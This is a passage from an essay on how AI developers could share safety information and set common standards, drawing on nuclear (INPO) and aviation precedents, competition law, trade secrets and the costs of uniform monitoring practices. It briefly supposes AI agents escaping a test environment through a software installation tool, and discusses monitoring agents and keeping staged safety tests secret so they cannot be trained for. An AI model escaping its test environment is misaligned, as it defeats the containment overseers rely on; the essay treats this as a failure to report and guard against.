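An auditor with several clients can also compare them. If it notices that a certain kind of monitor keeps failing at one company and that another has already solved the problem, it could pass on the general lesson without revealing anyone's code. INPO's visiting inspectors spread good ideas in much the same way. But if all six companies hire the same auditor, its audits will tend to miss the same kinds of problems at each of them.

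An auditor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who sees its report. A company that can replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one has little to fear from an audit. If the companies' own standards body certifies the auditors, the industry also helps decide who may criticize it. Such an arrangement can still work, since the nuclear industry pays for INPO, but insurers and a regulator backed INPO's inspectors. An AI auditor would have more influence if its report also went to someone who could act on it, such as an insurer or a government agency.

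### Obstacles to sharing

Competitors who coordinate risk violating competition law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company saw no need for a special exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and cited airlines as a precedent. But Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data.

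Sharing descriptions of a jailbreak is unlikely to harm customers, but agreeing to delay products or shut out a rival could. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far an industry can punish companies that break its rules. An exemption for sharing information would therefore leave the standards body with its hardest problem, which is enforcing those rules. A government agency could impose the penalties instead, as the nuclear regulator did when INPO reported a plant.

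Companies also want to protect trade secrets. They can often describe a failure without revealing how they built the model. For example, a developer could tell others that its agents escaped a test environment through a software installation tool, so that they could check their own test environments. Companies will find it harder to share why one training method produces better behavior than another, because that knowledge is valuable in itself. Developers will probably learn more from each other about containing and monitoring their models than about training them.

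Disclosure can also create legal risk, because after an accident a victim's lawyers could use an earlier near-miss report to show that the company knew about the danger. Aviation rules protect people who report mistakes promptly, but not from the consequences of an accident or a crime. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by barring near-miss reports as evidence in court while still letting victims sue over actual harm. But this might deprive victims of the best evidence that a company had ignored a warning.

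Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report reveals little about which of them wrote it. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a detailed account of an unusual failure could easily identify one. An independent organization could wait a few months or combine several similar cases before publishing, but competitors would then get the warning later or with less detail.

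A standard can also make an unproven practice permanent. Once auditors check for a certain test, companies have to keep running it even if a better one comes along, and a company that has passed may feel safe. King and Lenox warn that shared standards can create a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. A company that meets the standard can also defend itself after an accident by saying it followed accepted practice.

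Supporters of standards can reply that some precautions do not need years of evidence. It makes sense to require a company to have someone on duty who can stop an agent, whatever the exact size of the benefit. For less certain practices, the standards body could give the requirement an expiry date and renew it only if tests still supported it.

### What a common standard costs

When every company follows the same practice, nobody can see what would have happened with a different one. This is partly why the evidence about INPO is so uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all companies tend to adopt a program at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. They could study Responsible Care only because many chemical companies had stayed out. If every company had joined, pollution would still have fallen, and people would probably have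 credited the program.

Companies can therefore benefit from deliberately trying different practices. Suppose there are two ways to monitor AI agents. One allows 10 serious failures per company each year and the other allows 20, but nobody knows which is which. Six companies can all adopt the same method, or three can try each method for a year, after which all six use the one that did better. The table shows the expected number of failures across the six companies.

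| What they know at the start | What they do | First year | Each later year | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All adopt one method | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| Nothing | Split, then switch | 90 | 60 | 330 |
| 90% sure which is better | All adopt the favorite | 66 | 66 | 330 |
| 90% sure which is better | Split, then switch | 90 | 60 | 330 |

If the companies know nothing at the start, splitting causes no extra failures in the first year and prevents 120 over five years. If they are already 90 percent sure, splitting causes 24 extra failures in the first year and takes until the end of the fifth to make up for them. By then, new models may have made the comparison irrelevant. So the stronger the evidence, the more sense it makes to adopt a common standard rather than keep practices varied.

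The example assumes that the companies are otherwise alike and notice all their failures. But three careful companies might choose one method and three careless ones the other. A better design would have each company use both methods, assigned at random to different runs, so that it served as its own comparison. To combine their results, the companies would have to agree on what counts as a failure and how to count runs, and a common standard could define both. If they standardize how they measure results but not how they prevent failures, they can keep using different methods and learn from the differences.

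Catastrophes are so rare that a clean record proves little, and even a well-planned comparison would take too long. The companies could instead test their safeguards against the same staged failures and compare the results, as long as the organization running the tests kept the details secret and changed them often enough that nobody could train for them.
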